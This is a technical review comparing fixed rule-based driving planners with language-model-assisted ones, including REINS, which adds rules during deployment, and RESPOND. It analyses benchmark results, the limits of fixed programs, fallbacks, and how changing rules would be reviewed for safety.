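PDM-Closed's overall score fell from 92 on nuPlan to 42 on interPlan, and even 42 overstates how well it drove. In the lane-change scenes it never reached the required lane, but it still scored 62 for driving safely and comfortably. Rare scenes were a problem for learned planners as well as hand-written rules. DTPP tied for the best score among the learned planners, at 25.

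In the last two columns, a language model chose a behaviour once a second from a list: follow the lane, merge left, merge right, overtake, or stop and wait. PDM-Closed then planned the exact path. Llama-7B raised the score by 11 points, while GPT-3.5 lowered it slightly. The models often switched back and forth between overtaking and waiting until the car got stuck. Language models that planned the path without PDM-Closed scored between 16 and 22.

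These models are long outdated. More importantly, the comparison is flawed because the versions with a language model could change lanes, whereas PDM-Closed alone could not. Some or all of Llama-7B's gain might have come from the extra manoeuvres rather than from the model's reasoning.

### Results since then

PDM-Closed's lead in ordinary nuPlan tests also depended partly on the simulated traffic. In reactive tests, the other vehicles follow IDM, the same formula PDM-Closed uses. They keep to the centre of their lanes and respond mainly to whatever is directly ahead. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced IDM with a neural network that imitates recorded drivers, who also change lanes, cut in and edge around one another.

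| Planner | Random scenes, IDM traffic | Random scenes, learned traffic | Hard scenes, IDM traffic | Hard scenes, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 91.64 | 90.62 | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 83.21 | 88.46 | 68.83 | 75.70 |

PDM-Closed stayed narrowly ahead in the random scenes but fell behind in the hard ones. The hard set exaggerates its weakness, because it was built by searching for scenes in which PDM-Closed fails. But PDM-Closed had led on those same scenes when the traffic followed IDM, so the more realistic drivers reversed the order.

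Live language models have improved as well. *LUNA-AD* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model with 1.7 billion parameters that takes 192 milliseconds to estimate how suitable each of 12 actions is. A separate planner then turns the highest-rated actions into paths, which it evaluates partly with PDM-Closed's scoring function. In random scenes with reactive traffic, LUNA-AD and PDM-Closed both avoided serious failure 96.55% of the time, but PDM-Closed had the higher overall score, 91.64 against 87.02. In the hard scenes, LUNA-AD avoided serious failure in 90.44% of runs and PDM-Closed in 85.66%. The percentages suggest that there were 272 hard scenes, so the difference is about 13 scenes.

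A live model can score well below fixed rules. *Align2Act* (Jaisankar and Tandel, 2025) trained the older LLaMA-2-7B to reason through each scene and write out a path. The model scored 66.96 in random scenes and 52.95 in hard ones, more than 20 points below the rule-based planner PDM-Closed in both.

The old rules also performed well in a new set of rare scenes, including pedestrians running for a bus and bicycles blocking the pavement. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight planners on these scenes, which were chosen for their collision risk. The hybrid version of PDM-Closed scored highest, at 0.651 out of 1, followed by PDM-Closed itself at 0.644. The best of the others scored 0.616. *Dash2Sim* (2026), which recreates roadworks from dashcam videos, also reports that rule-based and hybrid planners performed better than learned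 ones, though PDM-Closed was very conservative.

### Three kinds of loss

A fixed program can fall short of live reasoning in three distinct ways, and each needs a different remedy.

- Input loss: the fact that should decide the action is not among the program's variables.
- Coverage loss: the variables contain enough information, but no branch handles that combination of values.
- Learning loss: experience after deployment changes nothing.

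PDM-Closed's failures on interPlan are mostly coverage loss. At an accident site, for example, it receives the exact outlines of the crashed cars. The outlines overlap and the cars aren't moving, which is enough to conclude that they have collided and won't drive off. But PDM-Closed has no rule for inferring this and can't move into another lane, so it stops behind them and waits.

Engineers can repair coverage loss by writing more rules. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) extends PDM-Closed into a planner called RAD, which can change lanes, use the oncoming lane, plan a new route at every step and relax some traffic rules when the road is blocked. RAD also considers typical paths taken from recorded driving. It scored 72 on interPlan, compared with PDM-Closed's 42. LAD, the paper's small language model, scored 40, and combining it with RAD gave 74.

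Fixed rules therefore recovered 30 points, and adding the language model brought only two more. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty in such benchmarks is the geometric problem of finding a way around obstacles, which doesn't require understanding what people intend. However, they wrote RAD after PDM-Closed's failures on interPlan were public. Its score is evidence that engineers can fix known failures, but it doesn't show how well RAD would handle unfamiliar scenes.

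These scores don't measure learning loss, because each scene is a separate test. PDM-Closed would fail at the tenth accident site just as it did at the first. Results from Yao and colleagues hint at what learning might add. Before the main tests, they had a larger model review LUNA-AD's failures in practice scenes and store corrected reasoning for later use. This raised LUNA-AD's success rate in the hard reactive scenes from 89.71% to 90.44%, or about two more scenes. The experiments with REINS, which can add rules during deployment, measure the effect of learning more directly.

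### When two scenes look the same

No amount of extra rules can repair input loss. Let $o(w)$ be the values that the program receives in a real scene $w$, and let $G(w)$ be the set of actions that would be acceptable there. Suppose two scenes produce identical inputs but have no acceptable action in common:

$$o(w_1) = o(w_2) = x, \qquad G(w_1) \cap G(w_2) = \emptyset$$

A deterministic tree $\pi$ returns the same action, $\pi(x)$, for both scenes. That action can't belong to both sets, so the tree is wrong in at least one scene, however many branches it has. Remembering earlier inputs helps only if the two scenes differed earlier.

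For example, two scenes each show a police officer at a junction where the light is red. The officer waves traffic through in one and holds it back in the other.

| | Officer waves cars through | Officer holds cars back |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | Red | Red |
| Person ahead | 12 metres away, standing still | 12 metres away, standing still |
| Vehicle ahead | None | None |
| Correct action | Go | Stop |

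The program receives only the first three rows. If it stops, it disobeys the officer in the first scene. If it goes, it runs a red light and disobeys the officer in the second.

Choosing at random doesn't help. If a share $q$ of the scenes with these inputs require the car to go, and the rest require it to stop, the lowest possible error rate is

$$\min(q,\, 1-q)$$

Suppose an officer waves cars through at one in 100,000 of these red lights. A program that always stops is wrong only 0.001% of the time, and no other program with the same inputs can do better. These errors would barely lower its average score, even though the car would fail every time an officer waved it on.

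If the car's perception system did report the officer's signal, the program could still fail because nobody had written a rule for it. That would be coverage loss, which an engineer could fix by adding a branch above the test for a red light:

```python
if obs.officer_signal == "proceed" and obs.junction_clear:
    return "GO"
```

Without the ability to learn, a car that had held up traffic at the junction all morning would do the same the next day, no matter how many drivers had honked.

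### A live model with the same inputs

A language model that receives the same variables has the same input loss. The proof depends only on what $\pi$ receives, so it holds whether $\pi$ is a short tree or a model that reasons for a minute. A model may answer the same input differently on different occasions, but this only reduces errors in one scene by adding errors in the other.

LUNA-AD has this limitation. Its inputs include the colour of the traffic light and each person's position, heading, speed and size, but not gestures. DiLu also works from a written list of positions and speeds. A model that uses camera images, such as Alpamayo-R1, has a chance of recognising the signal, and its written reasoning brought a modest improvement in difficult recorded scenes. In the officer's case, the advantage would come from the camera, so a fixed program could share it if engineers added a gesture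 classifier, but they would have to realise beforehand that gestures matter.

Live reasoning can help when the variables contain indirect clues. If cars in the next lane keep driving through a red light while someone stands in the middle of the junction, a live language model might work out that the person is directing traffic. A tree could in principle include the same test, because the inputs differ from those at an ordinary red light, but its author would have to think of it in advance.

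Even a direct description of what people are doing may not be enough for a planner to respond correctly. In a second set of tests, which included scenes with traffic police, Gu and colleagues added short descriptions of people's actions, such as "waving to stop a car", to the planner's usual inputs. The basic planner, IDM, did not use the descriptions and received an average penalty of 0.574 for violating the scenes' special requirements. When a 27-billion-parameter language model read them and advised IDM every two seconds, the penalty fell only to 0.561. These figures combine police scenes with many others, so they don't show how often the car obeyed an officer. The researchers left out hazards that depend mainly on appearance, such as potholes and small debris, because these were difficult to simulate.

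### Can the car simply stop or ask for help?

Defenders of fixed rules can fairly reply that a program doesn't need to understand an unfamiliar scene if it can stop or hand over control. The proof applies only when the two scenes have no acceptable action in common. If stopping is acceptable in both, the car loses time but stays safe. For example, waiting at a red light while an officer waves the car through is usually harmless, unless an ambulance is behind it.

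According to *AGENTS-LLM* (2025), PDM-Closed brakes and stays where it is if every proposal would break a rule. *SAH-Drive* (2025) shows the consequence at a construction zone and an accident site, where PDM-Closed stopped behind the obstruction while a planner that combined rules with a learned component got past.

Stopping more readily can also greatly reduce progress. In another version of their test, Gu and colleagues allowed the language model to order a stop. The penalty fell from 0.561 to 0.146, but progress fell from 0.600 to 0.395. The overall score, which also covers when to honk, was 0.309, below the 0.353 for IDM without a language model. Because they had adjusted the goals so that a car didn't lose progress by waiting where it should, much of the drop in progress probably came from unnecessary stops.

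A fallback also has to start at the right moment. This is fairly easy to arrange for coverage loss, because the last line of the program can return "stop" instead of "keep going" when no other branch applies. It is harder for input loss, because the program has no sign that information is missing. If an officer signals a car to pass a red light, the program's inputs show only a red light with a person nearby, which is a routine situation. LUNA-AD has a monitor that checks for a car that has stopped making progress, but it raises an alarm only if the light is green or there is no light, so it would miss a car that stayed at the red light despite the officer's signal.

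The car then needs a safe place to stop, not a motorway lane, and a command that can stop it, which ADRD's test setting did not provide. Handing over control requires a person who is available and has time to understand the situation. If that takes ten seconds, a car at 30 metres per second travels 300 metres, so it would have to request the handover well before reaching the problem. A remote operator would also need a camera view of the junction, because the program's variables would show only a red light and a person standing still.

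## A rule set that can still call the language model: REINS

Cui and colleagues built REINS, which starts with rules that a language model wrote offline, as in ADRD. When the car reaches a scene that the rules don't cover, REINS can ask the model for a new rule during the drive and store it for later use. This could reduce coverage loss and learning loss, but not input loss, because the model receives the same 44 variables as the rules.

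### Drafting the first rules

REINS chooses among the usual five meta-actions, five times per second. Its variables include the gap to the vehicle ahead, the time to collision, the weather and the free space in neighbouring lanes. Before the car sets off, the system prepares its first rules in five steps:

1. GPT-4o suggests which variables affect which others. For example, the gap to the vehicle ahead affects the risk of a collision.
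2. A statistical procedure compares these suggestions with driving data. Links that GPT-4o considered unlikely need stronger support from the data to survive.
3. For each variable, a small neural network learns to predict the next value from the previous 1.2 seconds.
4. GPT-4o turns each link into a rule with one or more conditions and an action. The rule also gets a confidence value, based on the strength of the link.
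5. A program sets the numerical thresholds from the data.

One way to set a threshold is to place it a certain number of standard deviations from the average:

$$\tau = \mu + k\sigma$$

If the average gap is 55 metres, the standard deviation is 20 and $k = -1.5$, the rule applies below 25 metres. Unlike ADRD's Coder, GPT-4o only has to identify a short gap as dangerous. But the rule detects unusually short gaps, which aren't necessarily the same as unsafe ones. If most drivers in the data followed too closely, the threshold would be too low.

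### Choosing an action

For each decision, REINS searches its database for up to ten rules that involve the variables active in the scene. A neural network then estimates how relevant each rule is and how well each action suits the situation. REINS multiplies these two numbers by the rule's confidence to get a score, $f$. If several rules recommend the same action $a$, it combines their scores:

$$P(a) \propto 1 - \prod_{r \text{ recommends } a} (1 - f_r)$$

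If two rules for slowing down score 0.6 and 0.5, their combined score is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$, so agreement between rules makes an action more likely. When rules conflict, safety rules take priority over efficiency rules.

REINS then uses its prediction networks to estimate what would happen over the next five steps (one second) if the car took each of the leading actions. It subtracts points for a time to collision below two seconds and for jerky movement, adds points for progress, and picks the action with the highest total. A short time to collision therefore counts against an action but doesn't rule it out. Cui and colleagues write in one place that REINS checks every action this way, and in another that it does so only when the combined rule score is below 0.7.

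### When no rule fits

REINS calls the language model when it retrieves no rules, or when even the best match is weak:

$$\text{Miss} = \big(\text{no rules retrieved}\big) \;\text{ or }\; \Big(\max_{r,a} f(r,a) < \eta\Big)$$

where $\eta$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. GPT-4o then proposes a rule, and the system sets its thresholds using recent driving data. REINS predicts the next $H = 5$ steps under the proposed action and accepts the rule only if all its conditions $p$ hold at every step:

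$$\text{Accept} = p(\hat{s}_{t+h}) \;\text{ for every condition } p \text{ and every } h \in \{1, \dots, H\}$$

REINS adds an accepted rule to the database unless the same rule is already there, in which case it averages the two confidence values.

If REINS rejects the proposal, it takes the best action from the rules it retrieved. If it retrieved none, it alerts a human to take over and chooses the action with the longest predicted time to collision. On a real road, the car would use this fallback while waiting for the model, and the new rule would be ready for later encounters.

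### One scene, a hit and a miss

Three of the published rules concern the vehicle ahead. Time headway is how long the car would take to cover the gap at its current speed.

| Condition | Action |
|---|---|
| Time to collision below 2 s | Brake hard |
| Time headway below 1.8 s, or gap below 25 m | Slow down or maintain the gap |
| Time to collision below 3.5 s and gap below 40 m | Slow down moderately |

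Suppose the database contains only these rules. A car travelling at 25 metres per second is 25 metres behind another travelling at 20. Its time headway is one second, so the second rule applies. If the rule's relevance is 0.9, the suitability of slowing down is 0.8 and the rule's confidence is 0.85, the score is 0.61. With $\eta$ set at 0.5, this is a hit. If the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared, REINS should predict that the car will match the speed of the one ahead after one second, with 22.5 metres between them. The car slows down without a call to GPT-4o.

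Suppose the gap is 50 metres but the car ahead is travelling at only 10 metres per second. The time headway is two seconds and the time to collision is 3.3 seconds, so none of the three rules applies. REINS retrieves them because they use the right variables, but the best score is only 0.1, which counts as a miss. The fallback is still to slow down, because that is the action in the retrieved rules.

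GPT-4o proposes slowing down when the time to collision is short, with a threshold of 4 seconds based on recent data. As the car brakes, the predicted time to collision rises from 3.3 to 3.75 seconds, which is still below the threshold, so REINS accepts the rule. The next similar scene can then match the rule.

The acceptance formula has a serious flaw if REINS applies it literally. With a threshold of 3.5 seconds, the system would reject this rule because braking raises the time to collision to 3.6 seconds by the fourth step, so the condition no longer holds. It would accept a rule to speed up when the time to collision is below 4 seconds, because accelerating keeps it below 4. The formula works for conditions that should remain true, such as having enough room in the next lane, but not for warnings that a good action should clear. Cui and colleagues describe the test as a filter for unsafe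 proposals, so their code may include safety limits that the formula leaves out. REINS would also apply its usual check to a bad rule when choosing an action.

### What 1,000 episodes showed

To measure the benefit of adding rules, Cui and colleagues ran REINS for 1,000 episodes of 20 seconds each in highway-env's Highway scenario. They compared it with a frozen copy that kept its original 88 rules.

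| Rule set | Rules | Decisions that called the model | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing, at episode 250 | 113 | 70.0% | 7.05% |
| Growing, at episode 500 | 127 | 48.44% | 6.11% |
| Growing, at episode 750 | 138 | 25.0% | 5.83% |
| Growing, at episode 1,000 | 145 | 12.81% | 5.67% |
| Frozen, all 1,000 episodes | 88 | None | 9.63% |

The collision rate, the share of episodes with at least one collision, was about four percentage points lower for the growing set than for the frozen set. It was also 3.8 to 4.9 points lower in the other five tests, which covered merging, roundabouts, junctions and two sets of recorded traffic.

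It is unclear whether the two Highway figures cover the same number of episodes. The model-call rates describe the 250 episodes before each checkpoint, but the paper does not define the collision rates this way. If they also cover 250 episodes each, 5.67% leaves out the early period, when crashes were more frequent with the growing rule set. The growing set's average collision rate over all 1,000 episodes would then be 6.2%, which reduces its advantage to about 3.5 points. That is still nearly three standard errors for two samples of 1,000 episodes, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

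Both collision rates are far too high for a real car, and the researchers acknowledge that they are not good enough for deployment. A rate of 5.67% means roughly one collision every six minutes of driving, though the researchers deliberately made the traffic difficult. All the systems received exact measurements. When the researchers added noise equal to 10% of each variable's standard deviation, REINS's collision rate rose to 8.14%.

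The advertised compliance of more than 98% is less informative than the collision rates. Compliance is the share of steps at which a system obeys its own rules, so a system with a few easy rules could score 100%. Compliance was 99.56% with the growing set and 98.00% with the frozen set, but the two sets had different numbers of rules. The researchers also scored every system against REINS's rules, and the ranking stayed the same. This comparison is fairer, although REINS still had the advantage of planning with the rules used to judge it.

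### Stored rules or live advice?

The comparison doesn't separate the value of storing rules from the value of consulting GPT-4o. During the tests, the simulator stayed paused while GPT-4o replied and REINS checked and stored the rule, so the growing system could use live advice in up to 70% of its decisions, while the frozen one had none. It would help to test the final 145 rules without access to the model, and to test REINS when it can consult the model but not store anything.

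The evidence is mixed on whether live advice contributed to the improvement. The collision rate was 5.4% in episodes where at least one new rule applied and 5.8% where none did, both well below the frozen set's 9.63%. If the new rules were responsible for most of the improvement, the episodes that didn't use them should have had a rate closer to the frozen set's, unless they happened to be easier. Live advice may therefore have helped. However, when the researchers started REINS with unsuitable rules from other traffic, live advice evidently didn't make up for them. REINS called GPT-4o in 86.2% of its early decisions and still crashed in 11.84% of episodes.

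The growing set might also have avoided collisions by making the car drive more slowly. Most of REINS's rules recommend slowing down or keeping the current speed, and the comparison between the frozen and growing sets doesn't include speed. *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?* (Jia and Li, 2026) shows how misleading collision rates can be without speed data. In its merging tests in highway-env, a program that always returned SLOWER avoided collisions in 98% of runs.

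Jia and Li also had a language model condense eight practice drives into at most eight rules, which the driving model then received with every decision. They repeated this with ten groups of practice drives. The car avoided a collision in 3% to 98% of runs, depending on the group, and the best results came from rules that made it slow down early. REINS's figures are averages over five random seeds, but without the results for each seed it is hard to tell how much its improvement depends on which scenes come first.

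The choice of language model seems to matter less, probably because the thresholds come from data in every case. The collision rate was 5.89% with rules regenerated by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 6.24% with rules regenerated by Qwen2.5-72B. Rules written by people did much worse in the same system, at 11.23%, but that result depends on how much effort went into writing them.

### Why 39,000 proposals produced 57 rules

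The call rates imply that GPT-4o made about 39,000 proposals in the 1,000 episodes. REINS discarded 2.1% for formatting errors and 18.0% after predicting their outcomes. It accepted the other 31,000 or so, but all except 57 repeated rules already in the database. An audit found that 54 of the 57 new rules agreed with driving guidelines, while the other three were too specific and never applied again.

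So many repeats are surprising, because a stored rule should prevent the same miss from happening again. One explanation may be that a suitable rule is already in the database but scores too low, which also counts as a miss. REINS then calls GPT-4o, which proposes the same rule again.

Another possibility is that the thresholds don't change. REINS recognises a repeated rule by comparing its conditions and action. The comparison probably ignores the thresholds, since these depend on recent data and would otherwise make most proposals look new. Suppose the database has a rule for slowing down when the time to collision is below 4 seconds, and a miss occurs at 4.2 seconds. GPT-4o proposes the same rule, and recent data give a threshold of 4.5 seconds. If REINS treats this as a repeat, it updates the confidence but keeps the threshold at 4 seconds, so the next scene at 4.2 seconds is another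 miss.

Between episodes 750 and 1,000, REINS added only seven rules, yet the call rate fell by half. The falling call rate may be due as much to changes in confidence as to new rules. When GPT-4o proposes a rule that already exists, REINS sets the rule's confidence to the average of the stored value and the one GPT-4o supplies. A rule can therefore gain influence because GPT-4o keeps proposing it with high confidence, even if it has not made the car safer.

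Cui and colleagues argue that the call rate can't rise as the database grows, provided that the mix of scenes stays the same. Real traffic doesn't meet that condition, because a car may enter another country or encounter snow for the first time. Even if the mix stays the same, the call rate could rise. If a stored rule has a confidence of 0.9 and GPT-4o proposes it again with 0.5, the average falls to 0.7, and scenes that used to be hits can become misses.

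### Starting with rules from other traffic

Cui and colleagues tested what happens when the traffic changes. They prepared a set of rules using only recordings of German motorways and roundabouts, then ran it in the simulated Highway scenario with all other procedures unchanged.

| Measure | Rules from Highway | Rules from recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls, first 250 episodes | 70.0% | 86.2% |
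| Collision rate at episode 250 | 7.05% | 11.84% |
| Model calls, last 250 episodes | 12.81% | 14.9% |
| Collision rate at episode 1,000 | 5.67% | 6.21% |
| Collision rate with frozen rules | 9.63% | 11.20% |

The transferred rules worked badly at first, even though both sets of traffic included motorways. By the end, REINS had nearly caught up, whereas the frozen version of the transferred rules had a collision rate of 11.20%. This is the clearest evidence that a fixed program performs worse when traffic differs from what its authors prepared for. The difference of about five percentage points again reflects both the new rules and the live advice.

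REINS needed hundreds of episodes to adapt, and it crashed often while adapting. A real car would need a safer way to get through that period.

### Driving while the model thinks

Getting a usable rule after a miss took 1.59 seconds on average, almost all of it spent waiting for GPT-4o. The slowest 5% of cases took at least 2.96 seconds. At 25 metres per second, the car would travel about 40 metres in the average time and 74 metres in the longer one. The fallback chooses an action in 2.6 milliseconds, so the car would still have a command during the wait.

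But the researchers did not report a collision rate for this arrangement. The 5.67% comes from a simulator that paused until the new rule was ready. On a road, the car would have to rely on the fallback in the scenes that its rules handled worst.

Misses would also overlap. Even at the final miss rate of 12.81%, a car making five decisions per second would have a miss about every 1.6 seconds. Resolving one takes roughly that long, so GPT-4o would be working almost continuously. At the initial rate of 70%, five to six requests would be in progress at any time, many of them probably for the same scene. A smaller model in the car could answer sooner, but it might write worse rules.

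### Reading and checking the policy

Each REINS rule is easy to read, but the policy as a whole is not. Someone who knows which rules applied still can't work out the action, because neural networks weight the rules and predict what is likely to happen next. The trajectory score can also lead the policy to choose a different action from the one the rules favoured most. By contrast, an engineer can trace every decision in ADRD's code.

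The predictions also don't prove that an action is safe, because REINS considers a single future for each action instead of every possible one. Each prediction covers only one second, while a car travelling at 25 metres per second needs more than four seconds to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The car may therefore be unable to stop in time even when REINS predicts no collision.

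The learned networks' predictions do help, however. When the researchers instead assumed that everything keeps its current speed, the collision rate rose from 5.67% to 8.47%.

### Reviewing rules that change

If a safety engineer had approved REINS's original 88 rules, 57 of the 145 rules it had after 1,000 episodes, or 39%, would be ones the engineer had never seen. A new rule can also change what the car does in scenes that the old rules handled well, because REINS combines the scores of all the rules that apply. Even without new rules, the roughly 31,000 confidence updates could change which action wins. If each car kept its own database, two cars that started with identical software could soon behave differently.

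International rules for driverless vehicles rely partly on oversight after a vehicle goes on sale. A United Nations forum adopted the first such regulation in June 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and must continue to monitor it on the road. They show that the risk is acceptable through a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. Meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* indicate that the drafts relied more on safety management and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

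This approach could suit a changing policy better than a single test before sale, but the manufacturer of a system like REINS would have to justify both the original rules and the process that creates new ones. The manufacturer could limit which actions and thresholds a new rule may use, replay earlier scenes after every change, and keep old versions so that engineers can undo a bad update.

People could also approve each rule before any car used it. Fifty-seven rules are few enough to read, although engineers would need to freeze the confidence values or review those too. But cars would then have to wait for that review before using a new rule, which would make REINS another form of offline revision, like FixDrive.

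### RESPOND: reuse exact matches, reason about the rest

*RESPOND* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines stored decisions and live reasoning in a simpler way. It describes the traffic around the car as a grid of five rows and three columns, with a risk level from 0 to 3 in each cell. If the risk ahead or behind is high and the grid exactly matches a stored grid that has a trusted action, RESPOND repeats that action without calling a language model.

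There are about a billion possible grids, and exact matches can cover only a small share of them, so RESPOND also stores partial patterns. For instance, danger in front may suggest a lane change, and danger on the left rules out moving left. GPT-4o-mini makes the final choice within these limits, or reasons without them if nothing in memory matches. After a collision, the system adds a corrected action or a new partial pattern to its memory, sometimes with help from the larger GPT-4o.

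The table shows the share of 30-second drives in highway-env that RESPOND completed without a collision.

| Setting | No memory | Exact matches only | Exact and partial matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 lanes, density 2.0 | 70% | 85% | 100% |
| 5 lanes, density 2.5 | 55% | 75% | 80% |
| 5 lanes, density 3.0 | 35% | 50% | 70% |

The full system built this memory from only six collisions. The version without memory could still consult the live model, so these results separate the effect of memory from that of the live model better than REINS's do. The stored lessons doubled the success rate in the busiest setting.

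In *XMind*, Guo, Dai and colleagues (2026) later tested RESPOND and DiLu with a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and kept their memories fixed during the test. In the busiest setting, RESPOND succeeded in 76.7% of drives, DiLu in 46.7%, and the paper's own system, also called XMind, in 83.3%. The two studies share an author, but RESPOND was a competitor in this one. Before XMind stores a lesson, it simulates each available action for four seconds in four versions of the traffic, a more demanding check than REINS's single prediction. Without this check, XMind's success rate fell to 78.9%, or about four more failures in 90 drives.
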